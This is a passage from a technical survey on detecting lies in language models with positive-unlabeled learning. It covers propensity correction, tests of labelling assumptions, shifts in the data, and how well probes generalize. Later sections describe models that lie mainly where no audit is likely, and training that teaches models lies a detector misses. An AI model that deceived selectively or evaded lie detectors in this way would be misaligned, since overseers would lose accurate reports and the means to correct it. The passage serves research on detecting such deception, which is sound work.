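where *e*ᵢ is the propensity of the labelled lie *i*. The formula treats every unlabelled answer as honest. A labelled lie with a propensity of 10% implies that about nine similar lies are among the unlabelled answers, where the last sum wrongly counts them as honest. The negative weight, 1 − 10 = −9, cancels those nine. Bekker and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the propensities are correct.

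The correction makes the estimate noisier. If each of 100 subtle lies has a 10% chance of being labelled, the number labelled typically varies by about three, so the estimated number of subtle lies varies by about 30. For 100 blatant lies with a propensity of 40%, the estimate varies by only about 12. Wrong propensities also bias the result, and underestimates do more harm than overestimates. Using half the true propensity doubles the estimated number of lies, while using twice the true propensity only halves it. Weighting cannot correct for a propensity of zero, because no lies of that kind are labelled.

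In practice the company rarely knows the propensities, and it cannot estimate them from the same data alone. The data show only how often each kind of answer is labelled, which is the propensity multiplied by the probability of a lie. If 15 of 100 similar answers are labelled, the same labels could result from 60 lies with a propensity of 25%, 100 lies with a propensity of 15%, or 15 lies with a propensity of 100%.

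Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues showed in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) that infinitely many combinations of propensity and class probability can fit the same data. They also proved that irreducibility, or even a region that contains only positives, is not enough to choose between these combinations if the propensity can be any function of the features.

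They describe two sets of assumptions, either of which is enough to find the propensity. In the first, an answer's features determine whether it is a lie, so a group of similar answers is either all lies or all honest. Any group with a labelled member then consists entirely of lies, and the labelled share of the group is the propensity. In the example, all 100 answers would be lies. In the second, the classes can overlap, but some answers must be certain lies, lies that resemble honest answers must be less likely to be labelled, and the propensity must follow a simple linear form. This might suit lies caught by a monitor, which probably misses the ones that look most honest. But both sets require every lie to have some chance of being labelled. For the company whose monitor misses all flattery, the first method would classify flattery as honest.

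Bekker and colleagues instead assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features. For example, an auditor might check more answers about finance than about medicine but be equally good at recognising lies on both subjects. SCAR then holds within each subject, so the company can estimate each subject's lie rate separately if irreducibility or a similar condition also holds there. This becomes impractical when the propensity depends on many features, because the number of combinations of feature values grows exponentially. Bekker and colleagues therefore also propose fitting the propensity and the classifier together by alternating between them. Gerych and colleagues object that this procedure can settle on any propensity and classifier that together fit the data, including the pair that implies the auditor has found every lie.

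A company can avoid having to estimate the propensities by setting them itself. It could choose answers for the auditor at random, with a known probability for each subject. If the auditor recognises every lie among the chosen answers, those probabilities are the propensities.

### How many more labels a company needs

When every kind of lie gets some labels, atypical labels increase the number of examples needed but don't make learning impossible. Mansouri and Ben-David measure the mismatch by a weight ratio, *r*. This is the lowest value, across all sets of lies, of a set's share of the labelled lies divided by its share of all lies. It equals 1 under SCAR, and it is low if some common kind of lie is rare among the labelled lies.

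Suppose 70% of all lies are flattery but flattery supplies only 1% of the labels, which are otherwise typical. The ratio is then 0.01/0.70, or 1/70. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that, for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule that picks the detector with the fewest flags among those that catch every labelled lie now needs a number of labelled lies of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln\!\left(1/(r\varepsilon)\right) + \ln(1/\delta)}{r\,\varepsilon},$$

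where *d* is again the VC dimension. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of (*d* + ln(1/δ))/(*r*ε) labelled lies. Both bounds assume that the family contains a perfect detector and that an answer's features settle whether it is a lie.

Ignoring the logarithmic term, a ratio of 1/70 therefore multiplies the required number of labelled lies by 70, from roughly 110 to 7,700 for a probe with ten inputs and from 41,000 to about 2.9 million for a probe with 4,096 inputs. More labels are needed because only one in 100 labelled lies here is flattery, whereas 70 would be if the labelled lies were typical. A sample of 50 labelled lies would have a 61% chance of containing no flattery. The required number of unlabelled answers does not change. If none of the labelled lies are flattery, the ratio over all sets of lies is zero, and no number of labelled denials gives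 a guarantee.

The upper bound allows one exception, which may help explain the results on censored models. The ratio only has to be positive for sets of answers on which two candidate detectors disagree. Suppose every candidate probe catches the same share of the flattery as it does of the denials. Two such probes could never disagree about flattery alone, so labelled denials would be just as informative as labelled flattery. A family of simple probes might behave this way if the model represents both along the same direction in its activations. The transfer from instructed pairs to censored answers is consistent with this explanation, though Casademunt and colleagues did not test it. The family must still contain a perfect detector, which is less likely the more restricted the family is.

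Laboratory lies can also include kinds that the deployed model never tells, which is harder to handle. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a good weight ratio is then not enough, because the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even with a ratio of one half and a very simple family of detectors. Their method for this case discards labelled examples that have no similar example in the unlabelled collection, then applies the usual rule. This seems a sensible precaution for laboratory lies, but the guarantee requires far too many unlabelled answers for a probe with thousands of inputs.

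### Testing whether the labels are typical

Knowing whether SCAR holds would help in choosing a method, because corrections for uneven labelling can reduce accuracy when they are unnecessary. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) compares a method that assumes SCAR with a more general one on seven datasets that satisfy SCAR. The method that assumes SCAR was more accurate on four datasets, tied on one and less accurate on two. The largest gap was on a set of small photographs, where it was 81.0% accurate and the more general method was 71.8% accurate.

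Their test of SCAR checks whether the labelled examples look like a random draw from all the positives. Nobody knows which unlabelled examples are positive, so the test first estimates the positive set. It trains a classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples and adds the highest-scoring unlabelled ones to the labelled set until the total matches the class prior. It then draws artificial labels at random from this estimated set, 300 times in the experiments, and measures how much each artificial sample differs from the whole set. The test rejects SCAR if the real labelled sample differs more than at least 95% of the artificial ones do.

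Teisseyre and colleagues recommend measuring the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the distribution of each feature separately. With it, the test kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven datasets. The test detected a moderate dependence of labelling on a single feature 24% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, and a stronger dependence 57% to 100% of the time. The experiments gave every positive some chance of being labelled, so they did not cover a case like flattery that the monitor never catches.

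The test is hard to apply to lies because it needs the class prior, and because its way of finding the positives is justified only if SCAR holds. Suppose the company with 10% lies has 10,000 answers, including 300 denials, 150 of them labelled. If the company uses its own estimate of 3% as the class prior, the test adds the other 150 denials to the labelled ones and stops. The labelled denials are a random half of this set, so the test will normally detect no problem, even though the set leaves out all 700 flattering lies.

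If the company instead enters the true rate of 10%, the test adds 700 more answers that look nothing like the labelled lies. The real labels then differ clearly from the estimated set, and the test rejects SCAR. This is correct, but the test would probably also reject SCAR if the true rate were 3% and the company had overestimated it. Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating the prior often leads to false rejections.

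*Identifying Labeling Mechanism in Positive–Unlabeled Learning under Unknown Class Prior* (He, Liang and Liu, 2026) presents a newer test that does not require knowing the prior. It builds several estimated positive sets, each with a different limit on the expected share of negatives, then tests SCAR on each set and combines the results with a correction for multiple testing. He and colleagues prove that these limits hold, and report that the test reliably distinguishes SCAR from SAR on synthetic and real data. But a set can contain very few honest answers and still leave out a whole kind of lie. The 300 denials contain no honest answers, so this test could pass them too.

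To find the flattering lies, someone would have to check answers that do not resemble the labelled lies. Among 100 answers chosen at random, about seven would be flattering lies, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. This works only if the checker can recognise lies that the monitor misses.

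## What happens when the data change after training

Even a perfectly fair sample of labelled lies only describes the answers a model was giving when someone collected it. In the mixture formula, *p* = π*p*₊ + (1 − π)*p*₋, any of the three ingredients can change later: the lie rate π, the distribution of lies *p*₊ or the distribution of honest statements *p*₋. Users may bring new topics, for example, or the developer may update the model. Biased labels make a detector wrong from the start, whereas these changes can spoil one that was right when the company trained it. The definitions settle which quantities each change affects:

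| What changes | What it invalidates | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Lie rate | precision, overall error, the best threshold | recall, false-positive rate, AUROC |
| Lies | recall, AUROC, precision, estimates of π from the old labelled lies | false-positive rate |
| Honest statements | false-positive rate, AUROC, precision | recall |

### A different lie rate

Suppose a detector has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On 10,000 answers, its precision depends on the lie rate as follows:

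| Lie rate | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |

The detector scores almost perfectly on a balanced test set, but at a lie rate of 0.1%, about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

If the company knows the new rate, π′, it can correct the detector without retraining it. Let *s* be the detector's probability that an answer is a lie, calculated for the old rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability *s*′ at the new rate satisfies

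$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If half of the answers in the training data were lies, an answer that the detector scores at 90% has only an 8% chance of being a lie when the lie rate falls to 1%. At that rate, an answer needs a score above 99% to be more likely a lie than not, or above 99.9% if the lie rate is 0.1%.

The higher threshold improves precision but misses more lies. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the corrected threshold at a 1% lie rate gives 80% recall and 91% precision. At 0.1%, it gives 60% recall and 86% precision.

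*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class Prior Shift and Asymmetric Error* (Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2018) shows that PU learning with a known new rate of positives is equivalent to PU learning that weights the two kinds of mistake unequally. Moving from a 50% lie rate to 1%, for example, has the same effect as counting a false alarm as 99 times worse than a missed lie.

The method that Nakajima and Sugiyama (2021) propose in *Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* does not need a lie rate during training at all. It estimates a density ratio first and brings in the rates only when it classifies new answers. With the ratio *p*₊(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which compares labelled lies with the old collection, a short calculation puts the threshold at

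$$\frac{1-\pi'}{\pi+\pi'-2\pi\pi'}.$$

If the lie rate stays at 2%, the company should flag answers that are at least 25 times as common among lies as in the collection. If the rate rises to 10%, it should flag answers that are at least 7.8 times as common among lies as in the collection.

All of this requires knowing the new rate. Mielniczuk and colleagues estimate it from the old PU data and a new unlabelled collection, and the simplest version of the idea uses only the share of answers flagged, *f*′. If recall *r* and the false-positive rate *q* haven't changed, then

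$$\pi' = \frac{f'-q}{r-q}.$$

When lies are rare, the estimated rate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate *q*. If 0.1% of answers are lies, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.09% of answers, and about nine in ten of those flags are false alarms. If the false-positive rate is really 1.1% but the company believes it is 1%, the company will estimate a lie rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate. Even if *q* is correct, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points on 10,000 answers, so the company could not reliably tell a rate of 0.1% from zero.

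### New kinds of lies

When the lies change, the old labelled lies no longer represent the ones a detector must find. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that a detector can still be trained, even if the old and new lies have nothing in common. The method needs labelled old lies, old and new unlabelled collections, and the lie rate in each unlabelled collection. Honest answers must also have the same distribution in both collections.

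In the first step, the company trains an ordinary PU detector on the old data and uses it to estimate the probability that each old answer is honest. The company then weights each answer by that probability. Lies get weights near zero, so the company can use the weighted collection in place of a sample of honest answers.

The second step finds the new lies by subtraction. Rearranging the mixture formula for the new collection gives

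$$\pi'\,p'_+(x) = p'(x) - (1-\pi')\,p_-(x).$$

The new collection supplies *p*′ and the weighted old one supplies *p*₋. The company can therefore estimate a new detector's risk without a single labelled example of the new lies:

$$R(g) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}'[\ell(g(x))] - (1-\pi')\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(g(x))]\,\right| + (1-\pi')\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-g(x))].$$

Here 𝔼′ averages over the new collection and 𝔼₋ over the weighted old one. The first part is the penalty for missed lies and the second the penalty for false alarms. The absolute value prevents a negative estimate, as the floor does in the non-negative PU risk.

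Suppose a model that used to lie only by denying things now lies only by flattery, and that 10% of honest answers agree with a claim the user made, compared with 16.3% of the new answers. If 7% of the new answers are lies, honest answers that agree with the user make up 0.93 × 10% = 9.3% of the new answers. The other 7% that agree must be lies, so the method detects the flattery without any labelled examples of it.

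However, the same 16.3% would appear if the model had stopped lying and its honest answers had become more agreeable. The method assumes that honest answers stay the same, which rules this out. The first step can also go wrong if the labelled lies are not typical of the lies in the old collection. If that collection already contained flattery that the monitor never caught, the weighted sample of "honest" answers will contain flattery too. In that case, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a method that corrects for biased labels. A company with a representative sample of labelled honest answers could skip the first step.

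Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the idea on handwritten digits, with odd digits as positives and even digits as negatives. When the labelled positives included only 7s and 9s, their three methods had errors of 7% to 9%, compared with 35% for ordinary PU learning. When the labelled positives included all the odd digits, so that nothing had changed, their methods did worse than ordinary PU learning, with errors of 10% to 12% compared with 5.5%.

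Their spam experiment is closer to lie detection, since spammers change their messages to get past filters. They trained on email from a 2005 collection and tested on one from 2007, in which half of the messages were spam. Their methods misclassified 25% to 33% of the test emails, compared with 35% to 41% for the earlier methods. A classifier trained on labelled 2007 email had an error rate of 0.6%. The legitimate email had changed too, from mostly Enron messages to mostly messages from a university server, so the experiment violated the methods' main assumption. The improvement over earlier methods despite this violation is encouraging, but the error rates are still poor compared with those of the classifier trained on labelled 2007 email.

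If the company simply applies its old labelled lies to the new collection, it faces the problem described earlier for laboratory lies, that some may be of kinds the collection doesn't contain. Mansouri and Ben-David call this positive covariate shift, provided that none of the labelled lies looks like a new honest answer. Suppose a detector reads *k* inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that any method can fail if the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples is below

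$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+\lambda)^k\,\left(1-2(2\varepsilon+\delta)\right)}{3}} - 2,$$

where ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and λ limits how abruptly labels can change between similar answers. With λ = 1, ε = 5% and δ = 10%, this is about 18 examples for ten inputs, 21 million for fifty and 700 trillion for a hundred.

Their own method, which discards labelled lies with no similar answer in the new collection, also needs exponentially many examples. It divides the space of inputs into small boxes and has to find out which ones are empty. Ignoring logarithms, the main requirement is a number of unlabelled answers of order

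$$\frac{(\sqrt{k}/m)^k}{\pi\,\varepsilon},$$

where *m* is a margin, a distance within which all answers have the same label. For ten inputs and a margin of 0.1, the numerator alone is 10¹⁵. The required number of labelled lies does not explode in this way. These are worst-case results, and activations may vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers, but the bounds do show that unlabelled data cannot be counted on to repair a mismatch in the lies.

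If the labelled lies can come from any distribution, some error may remain however much data the company has. With a known π and unlimited data, Mansouri and Ben-David's bound on a linear probe's error is the error of the best linear probe plus 4πΔ. The distance Δ between the old and new lies is twice the largest difference between the shares of each that fall in any region where two candidate probes disagree. A probe that flags nothing has an error of π, so the bound is useless once Δ exceeds one quarter, meaning that difference exceeds 12.5 percentage points. The company also can't measure Δ without a sample of the new lies.

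### New honest statements

Honest answers change whenever users raise new topics or ask for a different style, and a detector may count the unfamiliar answers as lies. Suppose the company's detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and 2% of the answers are lies. Then suppose a tenth of the honest answers shift to a new topic, on which the false-positive rate is 40%. The overall false-positive rate rises to 8.5%, and precision falls from 25% to 16%. If the company estimates the lie rate from the share of answers flagged, using the old false-positive rate, it will get an estimate of 6.6% and conclude that lying has more than tripled.

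The new topic can also cause reviewers to miss lies. If they have time for only the 650 highest-scoring answers, false alarms from the new topic will fill many of those places and push some lies off the list. Honest answers can also start to resemble lies. A detector that relies on flat denials becomes much less useful if users begin asking questions whose honest answer is a flat denial.

Retraining a label-free detector on the new collection could make detection worse if, like HaloScope, the detector relies on the directions with the most variance. By the formula given earlier, lies that make up 2% of the answers and sit a distance *D* from the rest add about 0.020*D*² to the variance. A new topic that makes up 10% of the answers and is half as far from the rest adds 0.0225*D*². The detector would then be more likely to detect the topic than the lies.

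A PU detector is easier to repair when the honest answers change but the lies stay the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd report Sakai and Shimizu's result that this case reduces to ordinary PU learning. The company discards its old collection and trains on the old labelled lies and the new collection. It still needs to know the new lie rate, which it can estimate only if irreducibility holds for the new honest answers.

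A new topic will probably bring both new lies and new honest answers, and a model update can change the activations for every answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that when both classes change arbitrarily, learning is impossible without further data or assumptions.

### Supervised probes on unfamiliar lies

The recent experiments on changed data mostly use supervised probes, which learn from labelled lies and labelled honest answers. These experiments therefore show how the signals in activations shift between settings, but give only indirect evidence about label-free training.

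In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on lies that four large language models told when instructed to. With the most data and full access to the activations, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. On the hardest new type, they performed at about chance. For the Llama model, the drop was smallest on a game in which the prompt can also tell the model to lie, so the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie.

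More training data often made this worse. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 examples raised the AUROC on familiar lies, but it lowered the AUROC on new types by 0.015 to 0.028 on average for probes that read the hidden activations. The decline only began after about 560 examples. This makes sense if the probe learns more from the extra examples about features peculiar to one type of lie.

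*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that probes learn the instruction. Its training data paired identical answers with honest and deceptive system prompts. On new data built the same way, four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. On a role-playing dataset, where the honest and deceptive answers themselves differed, the best probe reached 0.706. Model size may also matter, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.964 on the role-playing data.

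The July 2026 lie-detection contest tested detectors on three model families and two validation sets, Iris and Notus. The baseline judge did very well on Iris but averaged only 0.556 on Notus, so detectors that read text can also fail on unfamiliar data. EleutherAI raised the average over both sets to 0.926 with a text-only method and to 0.945 with one that also used the model's internals. On the last day, the team SAIN Groningen overtook both, with about 0.95 and 0.97.

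EleutherAI's researchers trained more than ten linear probes during the contest, mostly by taking the difference between the average activations of lies and honest answers in the organisers' labelled development data. The probes often did well on those data but then fell to chance or below on the validation sets. After the contest, the researchers ran five fixed probes on a wider set of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but had a statistically significant inversion on at least one, where it gave lies lower scores than honest answers. With 28 distributions tested, one inversion could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for inversions in all five probes. The researchers' final method used a single probe, and only for conversations that involved tools and contained no claims the judge could check.

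EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which a model always gave the same reply, that it didn't know the answer, although in half of them it did. Three judge models still detected the false denials with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the other model knew. This would stop working if the model being judged had learned facts that the judges had not.

Retraining a probe after a change can help or hurt, depending on the labels available. *The Truth Was Never Gone* compared retrained probes with a fixed one on a Llama model under 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive a rival. Probes retrained under each wording, using only conversations with an ally, had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with the rival. The fixed probe, trained under a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, both probes were perfectly accurate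 on new conversations with the ally, but with the rival the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A check on honest answers alone would therefore have shown no difference between them.

Retraining the probe worked better than keeping the old one when the task changed. In the original task, the prompt stated the fact that the model had to report or conceal. When a Gemma model had to infer the fact instead, the old probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a probe retrained with labels from both kinds of conversation reached 1.000.

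### Role-play and misleading cues

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* what probes follow when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a character's false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this broad use of "lie" for safety reasons, since users see the same false content either way.

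Most of the eight earlier probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But in this test the system prompt alone reveals which answers are false, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. The AUROC of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. That of the probe by Cooney, Africa and Irving, which uses the model's reply to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The AUROCs of two other probes hardly changed. One was trained on simple true and false statements in a chat format, and the other on paired honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt.

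To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built datasets in which truth conflicts with another property. In one, the correct answer is the less likely one, and in another it contradicts the character's private belief. The probes did worst when truth conflicted with following instructions. In that test, the instruction is to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the possible answers are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception had ranked the ordinary role-play answers mostly backwards.

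The cause is probably the same as for the reversed truth probes trained only on conversations with an ally. In most training data, the honest answer is also the compliant one, so the labels fit honesty and compliance equally well.

Once such a cue is known, a probe can be trained against it. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, their negations, and questions with a system prompt that called for the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on role-play answers when both followed the same character prompt, and 1.000 on all three tests of misleading cues. The perfect scores are unsurprising because the researchers designed the training data with those cues in mind. The role-play result is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. Other cues probably remain to be found. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but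 scored only 0.171 on the role-play answers with a shared prompt.

### Choosing what a probe may use

A company can restrict which activation directions a probe can use instead of adding training data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on labelled role-playing examples and tested them on three other deception datasets. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, then searched for a small subset that worked well on each new dataset. Probes restricted to about 8 to 15 directions performed nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

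The relevant signal was therefore present in the original activations, but the search needed labels from the new data. To avoid needing those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples at either end of each direction and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other settings. They kept the 19 highest-rated directions. On reports of insider trading, this raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search's result. On sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. How heavily the original probe relied on a direction did not reliably predict whether it would transfer. These results come from one model and one training set.

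Similarity between probes may help predict where a probe will fail. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe's performance in a new domain closely follows the similarity between probe directions, using a measure that accounts for how the activations vary. Measuring this similarity for a new kind of lie would presumably require a probe for that kind, and therefore labels. The paper recommends training on the most diverse data possible, but warns that new types of deception may still evade the detector.

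There is much less evidence about label-free detectors. Canavan and colleagues changed the data that such methods learned from, which is different from changing the data a trained detector has to judge. They also added labelled examples of an easy task to CCS training to try to exclude misleading features, but this helped only in some cases. They warn that these failures can go unnoticed, because people use label-free methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

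## Models that adapt to the detector

New topics and model updates change the data for reasons unrelated to the detector. But if a model's training rewards lies that go unnoticed, the data will tend to change in the ways the detector handles worst. The statistical problem is the same whether the model plans this or training merely favours answers that raise no flag.

Such an incentive can break the assumptions of PU learning in two ways. It can change when the model lies, so that the lies that matter never get labeled. It can also make the lies look like honest answers to the detector.

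### Lying where nobody checks

A lie receives a label only if someone checks the answer and recognises the lie. If a model lies mainly when there are no signs that a check is likely, most of its lies have a propensity of zero, however good the checker is.

Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 answers come from tests and 8,000 from ordinary use. An auditor checks every test answer and no others. The model lies in 10 of the test answers and 400 of the ordinary ones, so the true lie rate is 4.1%, but the auditor labels only the 10 lies from tests. If lies in ordinary use can be told apart from lies in tests by their activations, the detector misses the other 400 lies and the estimated lie rate is 0.1%.

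If lies look the same to the detector in both settings, the 10 labelled lies are a fair sample of all 410. SCAR then holds with a propensity of about 2.4%, and the company can learn from its tests, though 10 examples are very few. So this route causes problems when both the lies and the checks differ between the two settings.

Coudray, Keribin and colleagues (2022), in *Risk bounds for PU learning under Selected At Random assumption*, show how the difficulty grows as the lowest propensity approaches zero. They assume that the company knows the propensity of each labelled lie and that no lie has a propensity below some positive minimum *e*ₘ. For a family of detectors with VC dimension *V* and a collection of *n* answers, training on the propensity-weighted risk gives an expected error above that of the best possible detector of at most

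$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{V}{n\,e_m}},$$

where κ is a constant and the family must contain the best possible detector. The bound improves when every answer is clearly more likely to be one class than the other, but *e*ₘ stays in the denominator. If the minimum propensity falls from 20% to 0.1%, the company needs 200 times as many answers for the same guarantee. At zero there is no guarantee. Coudray and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound, which applies to linear probes when the propensity varies smoothly, so a cleverer training method would not help much in the worst case.

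Random checks avoid this problem if the company picks the answers after the model has given them. With 2,000 such checks, every lie would have a 20% chance of being checked, whatever the model expected, and the auditor would examine about 82 lies instead of 10. The auditor may still miss some of them, since positives that are hard to classify tend to have low propensities, as Coudray and colleagues note.

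The evidence that models behave this way is indirect. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite studies in which language models often recognised that they were being evaluated, and others in which models followed the rules during training but not after deployment. These findings make selective lying plausible, but they don't show how often a deployed model's lies depend on its chance of being checked.

### Lies that resemble honest answers

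The second route is easiest to analyse with labelled honest answers. Let λ be the true lie rate, and suppose a share β of the lies has exactly the same distribution of features as honest answers. Write *t* for that distribution and *d* for the distribution of the remaining lies. The collection is then

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda\left[\beta t + (1-\beta)d\right] = \left[1-\lambda(1-\beta)\right]t + \lambda(1-\beta)\,d.$$

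An estimator computes the largest share of the collection that could be honest answers. If *d* is not a mixture that includes *t*, that share is 1 − λ(1 − β), so the estimated lie rate is λ(1 − β) instead of λ. This is Yao and colleagues' formula for the error when irreducibility fails, with the two classes swapped.

Resemblance also limits detection. A detector that flags a share *q* of honest answers must flag the same share of the lies that look just like them. Even if it catches all the other lies,

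$$\text{recall} \le (1-\beta) + \beta q.$$

Suppose 10% of the company's answers are lies, 80% of those lies look like honest answers, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate. The estimated lie rate is 2%, and recall is at most 20.8%. For 10,000 answers and the best possible detector, the company's conclusions compare with the truth as follows:

| | What the company concludes | Truth |
|---|---|---|
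| Lies in the collection | 200 | 1,000 |
| Answers flagged | 298 | 298 |
| Lies flagged | 200 | 208 |
| Recall | 100% | 20.8% |
| Precision | 67% | 70% |

The company would believe its detector catches every lie. Its estimate of precision would be nearly right, so reviewing the flagged answers would not reveal the mistake. The detector's AUROC could not exceed 0.6, because 80% of the lies would rank no better than chance, but the company would need a representative sample of lies to measure this.

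More answers of the same kind don't help, because any sample of the collection and the labelled honest answers, however large, is equally likely with a 10% lie rate and β = 0.8 as with a 2% lie rate and β = 0. A larger sample would only make the company more confident in the figure of 2%.

Better training on the same features cannot raise the limit either. In their work on novelty detection, Blanchard and colleagues prove, without assuming irreducibility, that the detector that flags the most unlabelled answers at a given false-positive rate also has the highest possible recall at that rate. With enough data, the company can therefore find the best detector for its features without knowing the lie rate, but here that detector misses 79% of the lies.

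The data still provide a lower bound on the lie rate. If a detector flags a share *f* of the collection, the implied rate is lowest when recall is 100%, so

$$\lambda \ge \frac{f-q}{1-q}.$$

With *f* = 2.98% and *q* = 1%, this gives 2%. Blanchard and colleagues prove a version that allows for chance, so a company can show with a stated confidence that its model lies at least some of the time. They also prove that no useful upper bound holds for every pair of distributions, unless an answer can take only finitely many forms. This is true even under irreducibility, because lies can differ too little from honest answers for a given sample to reveal the difference.

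An exact match is an idealisation, but the limit on recall rises only gradually as the match becomes less exact. Let τ be the largest gap, across all rules using the same features, between the share of honest-looking lies flagged and the share of honest answers flagged. The limit rises by at most βτ, so with τ at 5%, recall in the example could reach 24.8%.

Labelled lies could correct the estimated lie rate if they were representative of all lies. A fifth of them would stand out from honest answers, as would 2% of the whole collection. Dividing 2% by a fifth would then give the true rate of 10%. If the auditor labels only the lies that stand out, the estimate falls back to 2%. Even labelling every answer correctly would not remove the limit on recall, because that limit depends on the features.

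### Using a detector in training

The best evidence about adaptation comes from experiments in which a lie detector influences a model's training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied preference learning, which trains a model to produce the kinds of answers reviewers prefer. They built a dataset of about 65,000 prompts, each with one honest answer and one deceptive answer, meaning one that the earlier conversation directly contradicts. They trained a probe on a correctly labeled 5% of the examples and used it to flag suspicious answers in the rest.

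Simulated reviewers then chose between the two answers. A careful reviewer handled the flagged answers and usually rejected lies, while a cheaper one handled the others and preferred a lie to the truth. The detector reduced the incentive to lie but did not remove it. With the reward values in the experiment, a lie beat an honest answer about 73% of the time if the detector missed it and 12% if it was caught.

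How often the model lied depended heavily on the detector's recall. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned through GRPO, a method in which a model generates its own answers and receives scores for them. The scores came from a reward model, which learns to predict the reviewers' preferences. When the detector's recall was below roughly 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the Llama model's answers were deceptive. In a comparison on 100 prompts, a model trained with a 57% recall detector lied in 93% of its answers, and one trained with a 95% recall detector lied in 8%.

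A short calculation suggests that deception rates were high because training selected for the kinds of lies the detector missed. If the reward model could not distinguish missed lies from caught ones, it would favour lying only when the detector's recall was below about 38%, the point at which reviewers would prefer lies and honest answers equally often. The switch to lying happened at a much higher recall. In later work that supports this explanation, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the more reliably a reward model scored undetected lies above honest answers, the more undetected deception the trained model produced.

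Training with DPO, which uses a fixed set of paired answers, led to much less deception, below 25% at realistic levels of recall. A model trained this way gets no feedback on its own answers, so it has less chance to learn which lies the detector misses. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also reduced deception. At about 70% recall, a strong penalty brought GRPO's deception close to zero, while with a weak one about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At 90% recall, the penalty mattered much less.

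These undetected lies still differed from honest answers. In the model that lied 93% of the time, nearly all answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught those but raised more false alarms. The β in the resemblance bound was therefore well below 1, even for the features the detector already used. Low recall at one threshold is weak evidence of resemblance, so a company should look at the whole distribution of scores.

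Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with larger models. At 99% recall, the share of undetected lies among the trained models' answers fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for one with 405 billion parameters. The share can be 14% despite 99% recall because the recall figure describes the original dataset, while the researchers counted undetected lies among the trained model's answers at a stricter, fixed threshold. In most of their comparisons, the starting model's deceptiveness mattered about as much as the reward model's preferences.

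A mismatch between the detector's training data and the new data caused a different problem, false alarms. Detectors trained on MASK led to about as little undetected deception as the original ones when recall was high, but on Qwen models they flagged more than 30% of honest answers at 90% recall. Even so, training can sometimes do without the careful reviewer. When Hollinsworth and colleagues penalised every flagged answer, honest or not, undetected deception did not increase by a statistically significant amount.

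Both studies used the detector only to label preferences, and both concern lies that are evident from the conversation. Neither tested whether the same thresholds apply to lies about information that only the model has. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and they note that preference learning is becoming a smaller part of training.

### Limits on adaptation

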